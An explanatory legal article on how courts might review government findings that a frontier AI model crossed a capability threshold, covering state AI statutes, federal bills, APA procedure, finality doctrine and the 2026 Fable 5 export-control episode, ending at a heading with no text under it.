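# Appeals and judicial review of government determinations about frontier AI capabilities

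## What a capability determination is and how one reaches a court

A capability determination is an official finding that an artificial intelligence (AI) system can or cannot do what a legal threshold describes. The threshold might be a level of skill at breaking into computer networks, helping a novice make a pathogen, or doing AI research without human help. Legal duties begin once a system reaches the threshold. A frontier developer, a company that trains the most advanced systems, might disagree with the finding and ask a court to review it.

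As of autumn 2026, there was no published ruling on a true capability determination. But courts have decided many disputes over technical findings in other fields. They have also reviewed designations, which are official acts that place a named company or product in a legal category with consequences. Most of what can be said about judicial review of AI findings is therefore drawn by analogy from these cases.

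The consequences of a finding depend on the statute behind it. An agency might halt a training run, require extra safeguards before release, fine a developer for not reporting what its model could do, or bar it from government contracts. A halt leaves expensive hardware idle while competitors continue their work. Even a finding with mild legal effects may worry customers, insurers and foreign regulators. The developer will often have a respectable technical case against the finding, because capability is hard to measure.

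Legislators have mostly avoided that difficulty by using the computing power that goes into training as a stand-in. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, describes computing power as a proxy for capability and capability as a proxy for risk. Developers can count the arithmetic operations in a training run and estimate the total before the run begins. But the count becomes a worse guide to capability over time, since better algorithms produce the same skill from fewer operations. A capability threshold avoids that problem, but nobody can generally measure capability until the model exists, and good benchmarks (standard sets of tasks or questions) are notoriously hard to build. Scores also vary with elicitation (the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and computing time that testers use to draw out what a model can do), so two competent teams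 can report different results for the same model.

### State laws: automatic thresholds

California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI statutes, but none provides for a capability determination. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, lets the European Commission designate individual models. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The heavier duties fall on "large" developers, whose gross revenue together with affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Under the statute's text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), both tests apply without a prior finding by any official.

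SB 53 requires capability thresholds, but the developer sets them. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it defines and assesses capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. This is, roughly, a foreseeable risk that its model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage. If a developer violates its framework, only California's Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation. A California judge could therefore have to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold set by its developer. In that enforcement suit, the Attorney General would have to prove the violation, and the judge would have no agency finding to review.

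California's Department of Technology must review the statute's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify that coverage. Both considerations favour counting operations over judging capabilities.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same two thresholds. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025. She signed amendments in March 2026 that aligned it with California's statute, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives a regulator a larger role than California's does. Under the amended text from the New York State Senate, an office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules, and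 no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file there. After notice and a hearing, the office can fine a company $1,000 for each day that a statement is missing or false. A company could contest such a fine, but the dispute would concern paperwork, ownership or revenue. The larger penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, again require a suit by the Attorney General. The office may add reporting duties by rule, but the act does not direct it to test models or determine what they can do.

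Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. Its coverage also depends on computing power, and most of its obligations fall on developers with more than $500 million in revenue (Freeman Mathis & Gary, *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill*). The act adds a new requirement that developers retain an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). That duty begins on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the act (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). An auditor might well conclude that a developer had misjudged its model. That conclusion would be a private opinion without the legal force of a government finding, though it might be useful as evidence in a later suit.

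### Federal orders and bills

Congress had not passed a federal AI law as of October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The executive branch had earlier defined a capability standard in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. The definition included models that someone could easily modify to reach that performance, and it applied even to models with safeguards against misuse. However, the order left the Commerce Department to set the technical conditions for the reporting duties, with 10^26 operations as the interim threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

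The closest thing to a real case came in June 2026, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The letter placed the company's new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under export controls and barred all foreign nationals from using them, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time (La Nouvelle Tribune, *Fable 5 et Mythos 5 suspendus*, 2026), so it cut off everyone, and the models stayed offline for nearly three weeks. According to the company, as relayed in Aydoğan Ağlarcı's *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (2026), the letter did not explain the security concern in detail, and officials had described only one limited way around the model's safeguards, and only orally. Anthropic replied that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the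 same capability.

Much of a future capability dispute is already present there, including a contested technical claim, a severe remedy and evidence that the company had not seen in writing. But on the company's account the government's worry was a gap in the safeguards. Officials did not announce that either model had reached a level of ability fixed by law, so the directive was not a capability determination in the sense used here. (Anthropic's lawsuits of 2026 concern a different act, the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk.)

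Several bills would create findings that a developer could contest. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, comes closest to a full procedure. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model on a written finding that it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order, based on a preliminary determination, would lapse after 45 days, and a final order after 90. The Secretary could renew a final order only on a fresh finding. The developer could demand an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary would bear the burden of justifying the order. It could then go to the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which would have exclusive jurisdiction, and appeal from there. The finding would concern risk, which depends on more than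 capability, so a very capable model with strong safeguards might not qualify. Still, the Secretary probably could not justify an order without evidence of what the model can do. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records the bill's introduction and referral to committee on 23 July 2026.

Anthropic's draft bill, which CNA described from a Politico report, would require the government to persuade a court before a model was suspended, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the developer would have to seek relief afterward. Under Anthropic's draft, independent evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department, which would then have to ask a judge of the same Washington court to suspend the model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

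The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would combine automatic and discretionary triggers. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) reports that the bill would pause systems trained with more than 10^25 operations until a federal review process is running. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026), a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would then authorise development and approve models before deployment, and could order dangerous systems disconnected or disabled. The computing threshold would apply without any official judgement, but officials would have to judge whether a system shows the dangerous capabilities the bill associates with superintelligence. The bill was still in committee in November 2026.

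### A hypothetical case

No such finding exists, so the running example is invented. Suppose Congress has directed an agency to determine whether a model "can complete, without material human assistance, at least half of research-engineering tasks that take a skilled person a week". After a positive finding, the developer cannot proceed with its next larger training run until the agency has approved its safeguards.

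The agency picks 40 tasks and runs the model five times on each. The model succeeds in 112 of the 200 runs, or 56%, which is above the 50% threshold, so the agency makes the finding. The developer repeats the test with other prompts and tools and gets 84 successes, or 42%, which is below the threshold.

The developer can argue that the agency's prompts and tools amounted to human assistance, that 40 tasks are too few to represent a whole field of work, or that the agency misread the statute. The statute sets a share of tasks, but both percentages are shares of runs. If a model completes a task by succeeding once in five attempts, even the developer's 84 successes might cover more than half of the 40 tasks. If it has to succeed every time, the agency's 112 might cover very few. Some of these objections concern facts and others concern the meaning of words, and courts treat the two differently.

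### The path of a challenge

If the statute also has no special provisions on review, the route to court comes from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA), which governs how federal agencies act and how courts review them. The Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025) lays out the general requirements for review.

A court normally reviews an agency's finding using only the administrative record, which is the material the agency had before it when it decided. In the hypothetical, the record would contain the 40 tasks, the logs of the runs, the scoring rules and whatever the developer had submitted. If the developer waits until the court case to present its rerun with 84 successes, the judge may not consider it.

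The next step may be an internal appeal to a hearing officer or the head of the agency. A developer suing under the APA must first go through this appeal only if a statute or agency rule requires it. Skipping an optional appeal saves time, but the developer loses a chance to put technical evidence into the record.

The developer then sues in a federal district court or, where a statute provides for direct review, petitions a court of appeals. It must show standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. A halted training run should easily meet this test. The developer must also show final agency action, a decision that ends the agency's deliberation and has legal consequences. The default deadline for filing is six years, but many statutes set their own. A court must also dismiss a case if the dispute is no longer live, which may happen when an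 agency withdraws its decision.

Filing suit does not normally suspend the finding. The developer has to ask the court for a stay pending review, which suspends the agency's decision until the case ends, or a preliminary injunction, which bars the government from acting on the decision in the meantime. The court's ruling on that request matters because the APA does not authorise money damages, so a developer that wins after a year's halt can resume training but gets no compensation for the lost year.

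On the merits, courts review most findings of fact under the arbitrary-and-capricious standard. The judge asks whether the agency considered the relevant factors and explained its choice rationally, but does not rerun the tests. An agency fails if it ignored an important aspect of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence. The court considers only the reasons the agency gave at the time, so government lawyers cannot supply better ones later. Where a statute provides for a hearing on the record, the test is substantial evidence, meaning evidence that a reasonable mind might accept as adequate. Judges decide what the statute means de novo (afresh), without deferring to the agency. From 1984 they had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, a rule known as Chevron deference, but the Supreme Court overruled it in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* in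 2024. The developer can also argue that the agency skipped a required procedure or violated the Constitution.

When a developer wins, the court usually sends the matter back to the agency (remand) rather than making its own finding about the model, such as a test score. The court may also cancel the agency's decision (vacatur) or leave it in force while the agency does further work. If the fault was poor explanation, the agency may test again, explain itself properly and reach the same finding, which the developer would then have to challenge again.

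Either side can appeal a district court's decision to a court of appeals, and then ask the Supreme Court to take the case, which it seldom does. If the case began as a petition in a court of appeals, the only next step is to ask the Supreme Court to take it.

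## Rule or order, and when a finding can be challenged: the law from 1946

The APA sorts most agency decisions into rules and orders. A rule is an agency statement of future effect that implements, interprets or prescribes law or policy. An order is the final disposition of any other matter, including a licence. Lawyers call the process of issuing an order adjudication, even when there is no trial-like hearing. A government could issue a capability determination in either form. The choice would affect who may take part beforehand, how soon the finding binds the developer and when the developer can sue.

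The definitions leave some room for that choice because a rule can apply to a single party. For example, the Federal Aviation Administration issues its airworthiness directives as rules, although a directive may concern just one model of aircraft and bind every airline that flies it. An agency could also draft a finding about one AI model as a rule if it meant to bind everyone who uses the model. But a finding on how one developer's existing system did in a test looks more like an order, and a court would probably treat it as one whatever the agency called it.

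### Who gets a hearing

The distinction is older than the APA. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the city had charged landowners for paving their street, and the council had set each owner's share without hearing them. The Supreme Court held that due process entitled the owners to argue their case in person and, if need be, to present evidence. In *Bi-Metallic v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), the Court rejected a similar claim after Colorado raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40%. Justice Holmes saw no practical way to give everyone a direct voice in a measure of that kind. He distinguished the paving case because it concerned a small number of people, each affected on individual grounds.

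A finding that one model can complete half of a set of tasks rests on facts about that model, so *Londoner* is the closer precedent. A regulation that fixes the scoring method for every developer is more like *Bi-Metallic*. The two cases are an awkward fit for frontier AI because a "general" rule might in practice bind five or six companies. But the distinction usually depends on whether the grounds are general or individual, so the small number of affected companies would probably not entitle each of them to a hearing on the rule.

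### How an agency makes a rule

An agency must normally publish a proposed rule in the Federal Register, take written comments from anyone, and explain the final version. The rule takes effect no sooner than 30 days after publication. Comments are useful for a capability test because developers and outside testers can point out a bad task or a lax scoring method before anyone relies on the test.

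It also creates a difficulty, because the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many agency cases, has required agencies to disclose the technical material behind a proposal since *Portland Cement v. Ruckelshaus* (1973). If the agency in the running example published its 40 tasks, developers could train on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would then mean little. The agency might publish the method with some sample tasks and withhold the rest, but no court has ruled on whether that would satisfy the requirement.

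An agency can skip the comment period for "good cause", meaning that comment would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. Judges read this exception narrowly. The D.C. Circuit accepted it in *Jifry v. FAA* (2004) for rules that let officials revoke the certificates of foreign pilots they judged to be security threats. It rejected it in *Mack Trucks v. EPA* (2012), where the Environmental Protection Agency had issued a rule without comment so that one engine maker could keep selling engines that missed an emissions standard. An agency with new evidence that an AI model can hack into power stations would have a decent claim to good cause, but a much weaker one if it had held that evidence for six months.

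The APA also exempts rules that involve a military or foreign affairs function. In March 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio declared that federal control over the movement of people, goods, data and technology across the border counts as such a function. Export Compliance Daily's *Notice Removing Trade From APA Review Ultimately Subject to Court Review* (2025) reports that lawyers expected judges to decide the point for themselves. Donohue (2026), in a *Stanford Law Review* essay on national security law, finds that courts have narrowed the exemption. An agency probably could not exempt a rule about domestic training runs merely by calling AI a matter of international competition.

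Developers may want more than written comments, such as the chance to question the agency's testers, but a court could not order that under the APA. In *Vermont Yankee v. NRDC* (1978), the D.C. Circuit had overturned a rule on the environmental effects of nuclear fuel, apparently because it considered the procedure inadequate for such a technical question. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that Congress had set the minimum procedure in the APA. Agencies could offer more, but judges could not require more except in very rare circumstances. A developer that wants to cross-examine a tester must therefore get that right from Congress or the agency, or show that the Constitution requires it.

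### How an agency makes an order

The APA provides for a trial-type hearing, with sworn evidence and a presiding officer, only where another statute requires a decision "on the record" after a hearing. Most adjudication is informal, and the act requires very little procedure for it. The due process principle of *Londoner* adds some protection, but how much notice and hearing it guarantees depends on the stakes and urgency. An order can also take effect on the day the agency issues it, with no 30-day wait.

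An agency can usually choose whether to act by rule or by order. The leading case is *SEC v. Chenery* (1947), known as *Chenery II* because the dispute had reached the Supreme Court once before. Managers of a utility holding company had bought its preferred stock while they were managing its reorganisation. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) refused to let them convert the stock into shares of the new company, though no rule had prohibited the purchases. In 1943 the Court set the order aside because the SEC had justified it on mistaken grounds. The SEC issued the same order again with better reasons, and this time the Court upheld it. The majority reasoned that agencies cannot foresee every problem, so they must be able to announce a new principle while deciding a case.

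An agency may therefore first define "material human assistance" in the order that applies the phrase to a developer's finished model. *Chenery II* allows this retroactive effect if the harm of surprise does not outweigh the harm of leaving the statute's purpose unmet. But under *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988), an agency cannot make a rule retroactive unless Congress has clearly authorised it.

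### The running example in both forms

If the agency proceeds by order alone, based on 112 successes in 200 runs, the developer can contest everything from the choice of tasks to the scoring, though it may have had little warning of any of it. The finding does not bind the developer's competitors, but they will read it closely because the agency will have to explain itself if it treats the next model differently.

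If the agency used only a rule, it might declare that every model above a certain training size has the capability. Every developer could comment on the proposed rule and would be bound by the final one. A company could not avoid the rule by proving that its model did poorly on the tasks, unless the rule allowed exceptions. Its best argument would be that the statute calls for a judgement about what a model can do, and that training size is too imprecise a measure of that.

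A more likely design combines the two, with the agency first making a general rule that sets the test and then issuing an order that applies it to one model. The Supreme Court approved a similar division in *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), a disability benefits case. Officials had settled by rule which kinds of jobs exist for people of a given age, education and strength, and they used individual hearings only to decide which category each applicant fell into. At her hearing, the applicant could not reopen the question of which jobs exist.

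Most of the technical dispute in the running example would then take place early, during the rulemaking. Suppose the rule counts a task as completed if the model succeeds in at least three of five runs. The threshold is half the tasks, or 20. The agency's 112 successes could represent as few as 11 completed tasks or as many as 37, depending on how they are spread across the tasks. The developer's 84 could represent anywhere from 2 to 28. Either set of results could therefore fall on either side of the threshold, and which side would depend on a scoring rule written a year before the test. A developer that ignored the rulemaking and waited for its own case would be unable to challenge that rule, or would at least find it much harder to do so.

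But it may be unable to sue over the rule straight away. A dispute has to be ripe, meaning ready for a judge and pressing enough that delay would cause hardship. The Congressional Research Service explains that a new regulation usually meets this standard if companies must comply at once or risk serious penalties. If nobody has to change their daily operations, judges may prefer to wait until the agency applies the rule to someone. They could well do so for a rule that only describes a test. The cautious course would be to comment fully and, if the statute sets a short deadline for challenging the rule, to sue before it passes anyway.

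A two-stage design has a drawback for the government too, because AI tests go out of date quickly and each revision of the rule would require another round of comment. The agency could put the details in guidance, which needs no comment period, but guidance is not binding, so the agency would have to defend the details again in every order.

### When a finding is final

Under the APA, a court cannot review a finding until it is final, even if the finding is unlawful. Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), a finding is final when the agency has finished deliberating and the finding has legal consequences.

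In *Bennett*, the agency that made the finding was not the one that acted on it. The Fish and Wildlife Service had issued an opinion concluding that a federal irrigation project threatened two species of fish and that its operators should keep reservoirs above a certain level. Ranchers who wanted the water sued. Formally, the opinion was only advice to the Bureau of Reclamation, which ran the project. But the Bureau could lawfully harm the fish only if it followed the opinion's conditions, and ignoring them would have been risky. The Court held that the opinion was final because it changed the Bureau's legal position.

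*FTC v. Standard Oil Company of California* (1980) marks the other side of the line. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had issued a complaint against eight oil companies, declaring that it had "reason to believe" they had broken the law. One of them sued to have the complaint withdrawn. The Court held that the complaint was only a decision to look further. It obliged the company to defend itself before the agency, and the expense of doing so, however large, was not a legal consequence of the kind required. (A company that attacks the constitutionality of the agency's tribunal can now go to court earlier, under *Axon v. FTC* of 2023.)

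Two later wetlands cases are the closest parallels to a capability finding. In *Sackett v. EPA* (2012), an Idaho couple had put fill on part of a building lot. The EPA found that the lot contained protected wetlands, ordered the couple to restore it, and refused them a hearing. A unanimous Court allowed immediate review (Mogharabi, Apple and Bauman, *Déjà vu*, 2018). The couple could not force the EPA to sue them, and while they waited they faced potential penalties of up to $75,000 a day, by the government's estimate.

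*Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes* (2016) went further, since the Corps had not ordered anyone to do anything. Companies that wanted to mine peat in Minnesota had asked whether the land contained federally protected waters, and the Corps formally answered that it did. The Court held 8 to 0 that this "jurisdictional determination" was itself final, according to SCOTUSblog's *United States Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes Co., Inc* (2016). It denied the companies the five years of protection from a government suit that a negative answer would have given them. They could apply for a permit, which took the average applicant more than two years and cost over $270,000, or dig without one and risk heavy fines. The Court did not think they should have to do either before challenging the finding in court.

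The government argued in both cases that the agency might still change its decision. The Court gave this argument little weight, because agencies can revise almost anything in light of new information. That matters for AI because a developer can release a new version every few weeks and an agency can always offer to test again.

*Hawkes* left some doubt about its reach. Justice Kagan wrote separately that the five-year protection was central to her vote, while Justice Ginsburg thought the finding was final without it. *Final Agency Action After Hawkes*, a law journal article, concludes that the opinions leave much open about what "final agency action" means. The analogy to *Hawkes* would be weaker under a statute that gave developers no protection after a negative finding, although a finding that halts a training run would not need the analogy.

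### Four acts an agency might take

A government institute might test a model and publish a report of the results. If no statute attaches a consequence to the report, the developer probably cannot sue over it under the APA, even if it loses customers as a result. The tobacco industry sued over a 1993 EPA report that classified second-hand smoke as a known human carcinogen. In *Flue-Cured Tobacco Cooperative v. EPA* (2002), a federal appeals court held that it could not review the report, however much the report influenced others.

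A preliminary notice would normally fail the test as well. If the agency writes that it "has reason to believe" the model has crossed the threshold and invites a reply within 30 days, the situation closely resembles *Standard Oil*, and the developer should submit its rerun for the record and wait. A notice that stops training while the agency decides is a harder case, because it has immediate effects but is still tentative. Congress can avoid the problem by providing a separate way to contest such a notice, as the FRONTIER Act bill would by giving developers under a provisional order an expedited hearing.

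The formal finding in the running example should easily count as final agency action, because the agency has finished its work and the developer may not begin its next training run without approval. The case for finality is stronger than in *Hawkes*, where the owners could have started digging at their own risk.

The fourth possibility is a finding that only triggers a later decision. Whether the developer can challenge such a finding depends on how free the later decision-maker is to depart from it. If a second agency can do so only at legal risk, *Bennett* suggests that the developer may sue at once. If the finding is a recommendation to the President, it may be unreviewable. The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that a census report from the Secretary of Commerce was not final because the President could still have it changed. It also held that the President is not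 an "agency" under the APA, so the developer could not use the act to challenge the President's own decision either. Congress could therefore put a capability finding largely beyond APA review by leaving the last step to the President, though the developer could still bring constitutional claims.

### A finding announced on social media

Nobody had tested these doctrines on an AI company until the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over the military use of Claude. On 27 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth posted a statement on X directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also announced that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed in a letter dated 3 March.

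In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), decided in the Northern District of California on 27 August, Judge Rita Lin held that the ban in Hegseth's post on doing business with Anthropic was final agency action. The government had argued that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote, because he plainly lacked the authority to order it. Lin replied that judges could never correct unlawful actions if an agency's lack of authority made them unreviewable. She noted that Hegseth headed the department and that his post required immediate compliance. Law firms had already advised defence contractors to reconsider their dealings with the company.

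Lin found the other half of the post more difficult. Anthropic argued that Hegseth had made his decision and left his staff only the paperwork, since he had not asked them to "consider" anything. The government answered that legal consequences came only with the formal designation in March. Lin called the question "a close call" and did not decide it, because she found the designation unlawful either way.

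Her ruling does not bind other judges, but it gives some idea of how they might treat a capability finding posted in the same way. If a cabinet secretary wrote that a named model had crossed the threshold and that nobody could use it from that day, the post would probably be final. If the secretary wrote that an agency had been told to make such a finding, the developer could not be sure whether the post was final. This is a problem where the filing deadline is short, because the time to file may run from the date of the post. A careful developer would challenge both the post and the later document.

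### Requests and threats

Officials may prefer to ask a developer to hold a model back. A request has no legal consequences by itself and will rarely be final agency action. But if the request carries a threat, the developer may have a claim under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech.

In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had written to book distributors listing titles it considered unfit for the young. The commission could not prosecute anyone, but its letters thanked distributors in advance for their cooperation and mentioned its duty to recommend prosecutions. A police officer usually called soon afterwards. One distributor stopped selling the books, and the publishers sued. They won in the Supreme Court, which looked past the form of the letters and found a system of informal censorship.

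The Court returned to the subject in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association alleged that New York's financial regulator had told insurers she would overlook their other violations if they stopped doing business with the group. The Court held unanimously that the alleged conduct, if proven, would violate the First Amendment. Officials may criticise and try to persuade, but may not use their power over a company to punish or suppress speech. Judges consider the official's authority, how the official worded the request, whether it referred to adverse consequences and whether the listener took it as a threat.

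Both cases concerned speech, and courts have not settled whether releasing an AI model counts as speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a challenge to export controls on encryption, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The numbers that make up a trained model are harder to defend on that ground because no one can read them. A developer would have a better claim if officials objected to what it had published about its model, or threatened it because of its views on regulation.

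The government will have many opportunities to make such requests. On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to build a framework under which companies could voluntarily submit their most advanced models for review before release, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. An agency with concerns about a model could ask the company to delay its release. If the company agrees, the agency may never make a decision that a court could review.

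### The suspension of Fable 5

Something like this seems to have preceded the suspension of Claude Fable 5 later that month. According to David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, a trusted partner of both sides showed officials a way around the model's safeguards, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused (relayed in Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). The Commerce Department's letter followed on 12 June, and a US official confirmed that the department had sent it (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

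The letter was an "is informed" notice, which tells one company in writing that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductor sales to China and often follows them with public restrictions. Under the APA, the letter looks like an order because it applied to one company and took effect immediately, and it would easily have met the test in *Bennett*.

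The APA did not apply, however. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* section on export controls excludes these functions, with two exceptions, from the act's provisions on rulemaking, adjudication and judicial review. That leaves ultra vires review, in which a court asks only whether officials plainly exceeded their powers. This offers challengers little, as the D.C. Circuit showed in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022). Commerce had put a Xinjiang textile company on its list of restricted foreign parties for using forced labour, which the company denied. The company argued that the law allowed listing for threats such as weapons proliferation and terrorism, but not for human-rights abuses. The court said the company had to show that Commerce had violated a clear and mandatory limit in the statute, not just made an ordinary mistake about the law or the facts. Judges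 would also give the government extra deference because the subject was foreign policy.

That standard would have made it hard for the best arguments against the Fable letter to succeed. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, yet restricted every foreign national. The essay also questions whether answering a user's prompt "releases" the model's technology, as the export rules require, because the user never sees its code or weights. The government might well have lost on these points under ordinary APA review. Under *Changji Esquel*, however, a judge could agree that Commerce had misread its own regulations and still uphold the letter. The D.C. Circuit even doubted that an agency's breach of its own regulations can support an ultra vires claim. A dispute over test scores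 would be no more likely to succeed, because it is about facts.

No court reached the question. Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company, sued in Washington on 23 June and asked the court to vacate the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. About a week later, Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the controls, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), and Legion dropped its case. Legion might have argued that the case should continue because the government could impose the same controls again. A defendant cannot always end a lawsuit by stopping the conduct that prompted it, but the Congressional Research Service notes that some appeals courts are readier to dismiss such a case when the defendant is a government agency.

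### Deadlines, and contesting a finding later

For a named developer, the APA's default six-year limit begins on the day the finding takes effect against it. A company that comes under a general rule later may have longer to sue. In *Corner Post v. Federal Reserve* (2024), a North Dakota truck stop that opened in 2018 joined a suit in 2021 to challenge a 2011 rule on debit-card fees. Lower courts had mostly counted the six years from the date of the rule, but the Supreme Court held that they run from the date the rule injures the party suing. If an agency set its capability test in 2028, a developer founded in 2033 could still challenge the test several years after that.

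Congress can prevent this by setting a different deadline. Many regulatory statutes allow challenges only within 60 days of the agency's decision, and *Corner Post* does not extend a limit that runs from a fixed event. An AI statute might well include such a limit, because developers and regulators both need to know which test applies.

A developer that misses such a deadline may get another chance when the government sues it for a penalty. *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025) arose from a private suit over unwanted fax advertisements. While the suit was pending, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) declared that the law did not cover faxes received through an online service. Under the Hobbs Act, anyone who disagreed with the FCC had 60 days to petition a court of appeals. The trial judge thought that the FCC's reading therefore bound him. The Supreme Court held,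 6 to 3, that a trial judge in an enforcement case must interpret the statute independently, with appropriate respect for the agency's view, unless Congress has clearly barred such review. Justice Kagan argued in dissent that Congress had given the courts of appeals exclusive power over the validity of these orders and that the decision would let people ignore the deadline.

Suppose the agency in the running example reads "material human assistance" to exclude any help that a tester writes into a prompt. The developer does not challenge that reading, begins a larger training run, and faces a penalty suit two years later. The developer could then ask the trial judge to reject the agency's reading, unless the AI statute barred such late challenges, as the Clean Air Act does.

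*McLaughlin* concerned the meaning of a statute, so it does not establish that the developer could also reopen the test results. In *B&B Hardware v. Hargis* (2015), the Supreme Court confirmed that an agency's findings can bind the parties in later litigation if they had a full and fair chance to contest them. If the agency held a formal hearing with witnesses, a judge might well treat the 112 successes as settled. If the agency reached its finding by exchanging a few letters with the developer, the developer would have a much better chance of contesting the number.

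## How closely courts examine technical findings, 1976 to 2025

A developer that sues in time faces a judge who probably could not have run the agency's tests. Federal judges have disagreed since the 1970s about how to review technical findings in that position. They developed their approaches in cases on pollution, nuclear waste, car safety and e-cigarettes, so every application to AI below is an argument from analogy.

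### Leaded gasoline and incomplete evidence

The modern law begins with the D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). The Clean Air Act let the EPA restrict a fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger" public health. The EPA concluded that lead from car exhausts posed a significant risk, especially to city children, and ordered refiners to reduce the lead in gasoline over five years. The additive manufacturers argued that the agency had to prove actual harm. The EPA would have struggled to prove this, because people also take in lead from food and old paint, and lead in the blood has the same effect whatever its source.

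The EPA relied on theoretical calculations, surveys comparing lead in the air with lead in people's blood, and two small laboratory studies, one of which exposed volunteer prisoners to leaded air for weeks. The manufacturers criticized all of this evidence, but the court upheld the rule by 5 to 4. Judge Skelly Wright reasoned that danger is a matter of risk, so the agency could draw conclusions from trends and imperfect data, though not from "hunches or wild guesses". He reasoned that many inconclusive studies can together support a conclusion, so he did not look for a single decisive one. He added that the court might well have upheld the opposite decision on the same record of more than 10,000 pages.

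Judge Wilkey's dissent pointed out that other federal departments with their own scientists had told the EPA that its evidence was weak, but this did not sway the majority. If government testers disagreed about a developer's model, the developer could usefully cite that disagreement, but under this precedent it would not be enough to win.

*Ethyl* would help an AI agency most under a statute written in terms of danger or risk. The court contrasted the "will endanger" clause with a neighbouring one, which let the EPA act against additives that impaired emission-control devices. The agency needed factual findings under the device clause, because whether a device still works is a question of fact. The statute in the running example looks more like the device clause, because its test is whether a model can complete half of a set of tasks. The FRONTIER Act bill, which uses the phrase "imminent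 catastrophic risk", would leave more room for prediction.

The court also accepted the EPA's reason for giving more weight to studies that found elevated lead levels, which was that uncontrolled variables can easily hide a real effect and are less likely to produce a false one. An AI agency could make a similar argument for giving less weight to low test scores, since poor prompting can hide an ability the model has. But it would have to rule out leaked test answers, which can make a model look more capable than it is.

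### Bazelon against Leventhal

Chief Judge David Bazelon and Judge Harold Leventhal both voted to uphold the lead rule, but they wrote separately about how courts should review such decisions. Bazelon considered it "dangerously unreliable" for "technically illiterate judges" to review scientific evidence. He wanted courts to insist on a process that opened the agency's reasoning to scientists and the public, and to be more restrained in reviewing the evidence itself.

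Leventhal took this as a proposal that courts give up reviewing technical findings. He argued that Congress had delegated broad powers to agencies on the understanding that courts would check how those powers were used. Judges already learned the technology they needed to decide patent cases. They needed only enough background to tell whether an agency's decision was rational, and if that proved too difficult, Congress could create specialised courts.

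Two years later, *Vermont Yankee* ruled out much of Bazelon's approach by barring judges from adding procedures that Congress had not required. A court that doubted an AI agency's testing could not order it to let outside scientists repeat the tests. It would have to read the record, roughly as Leventhal described. Wright's majority opinion had set out the same task, which lawyers call "hard look" review. Judges must work harder to understand the evidence when a case is more technical, but then ask only whether the decision was rational.

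### The State Farm test

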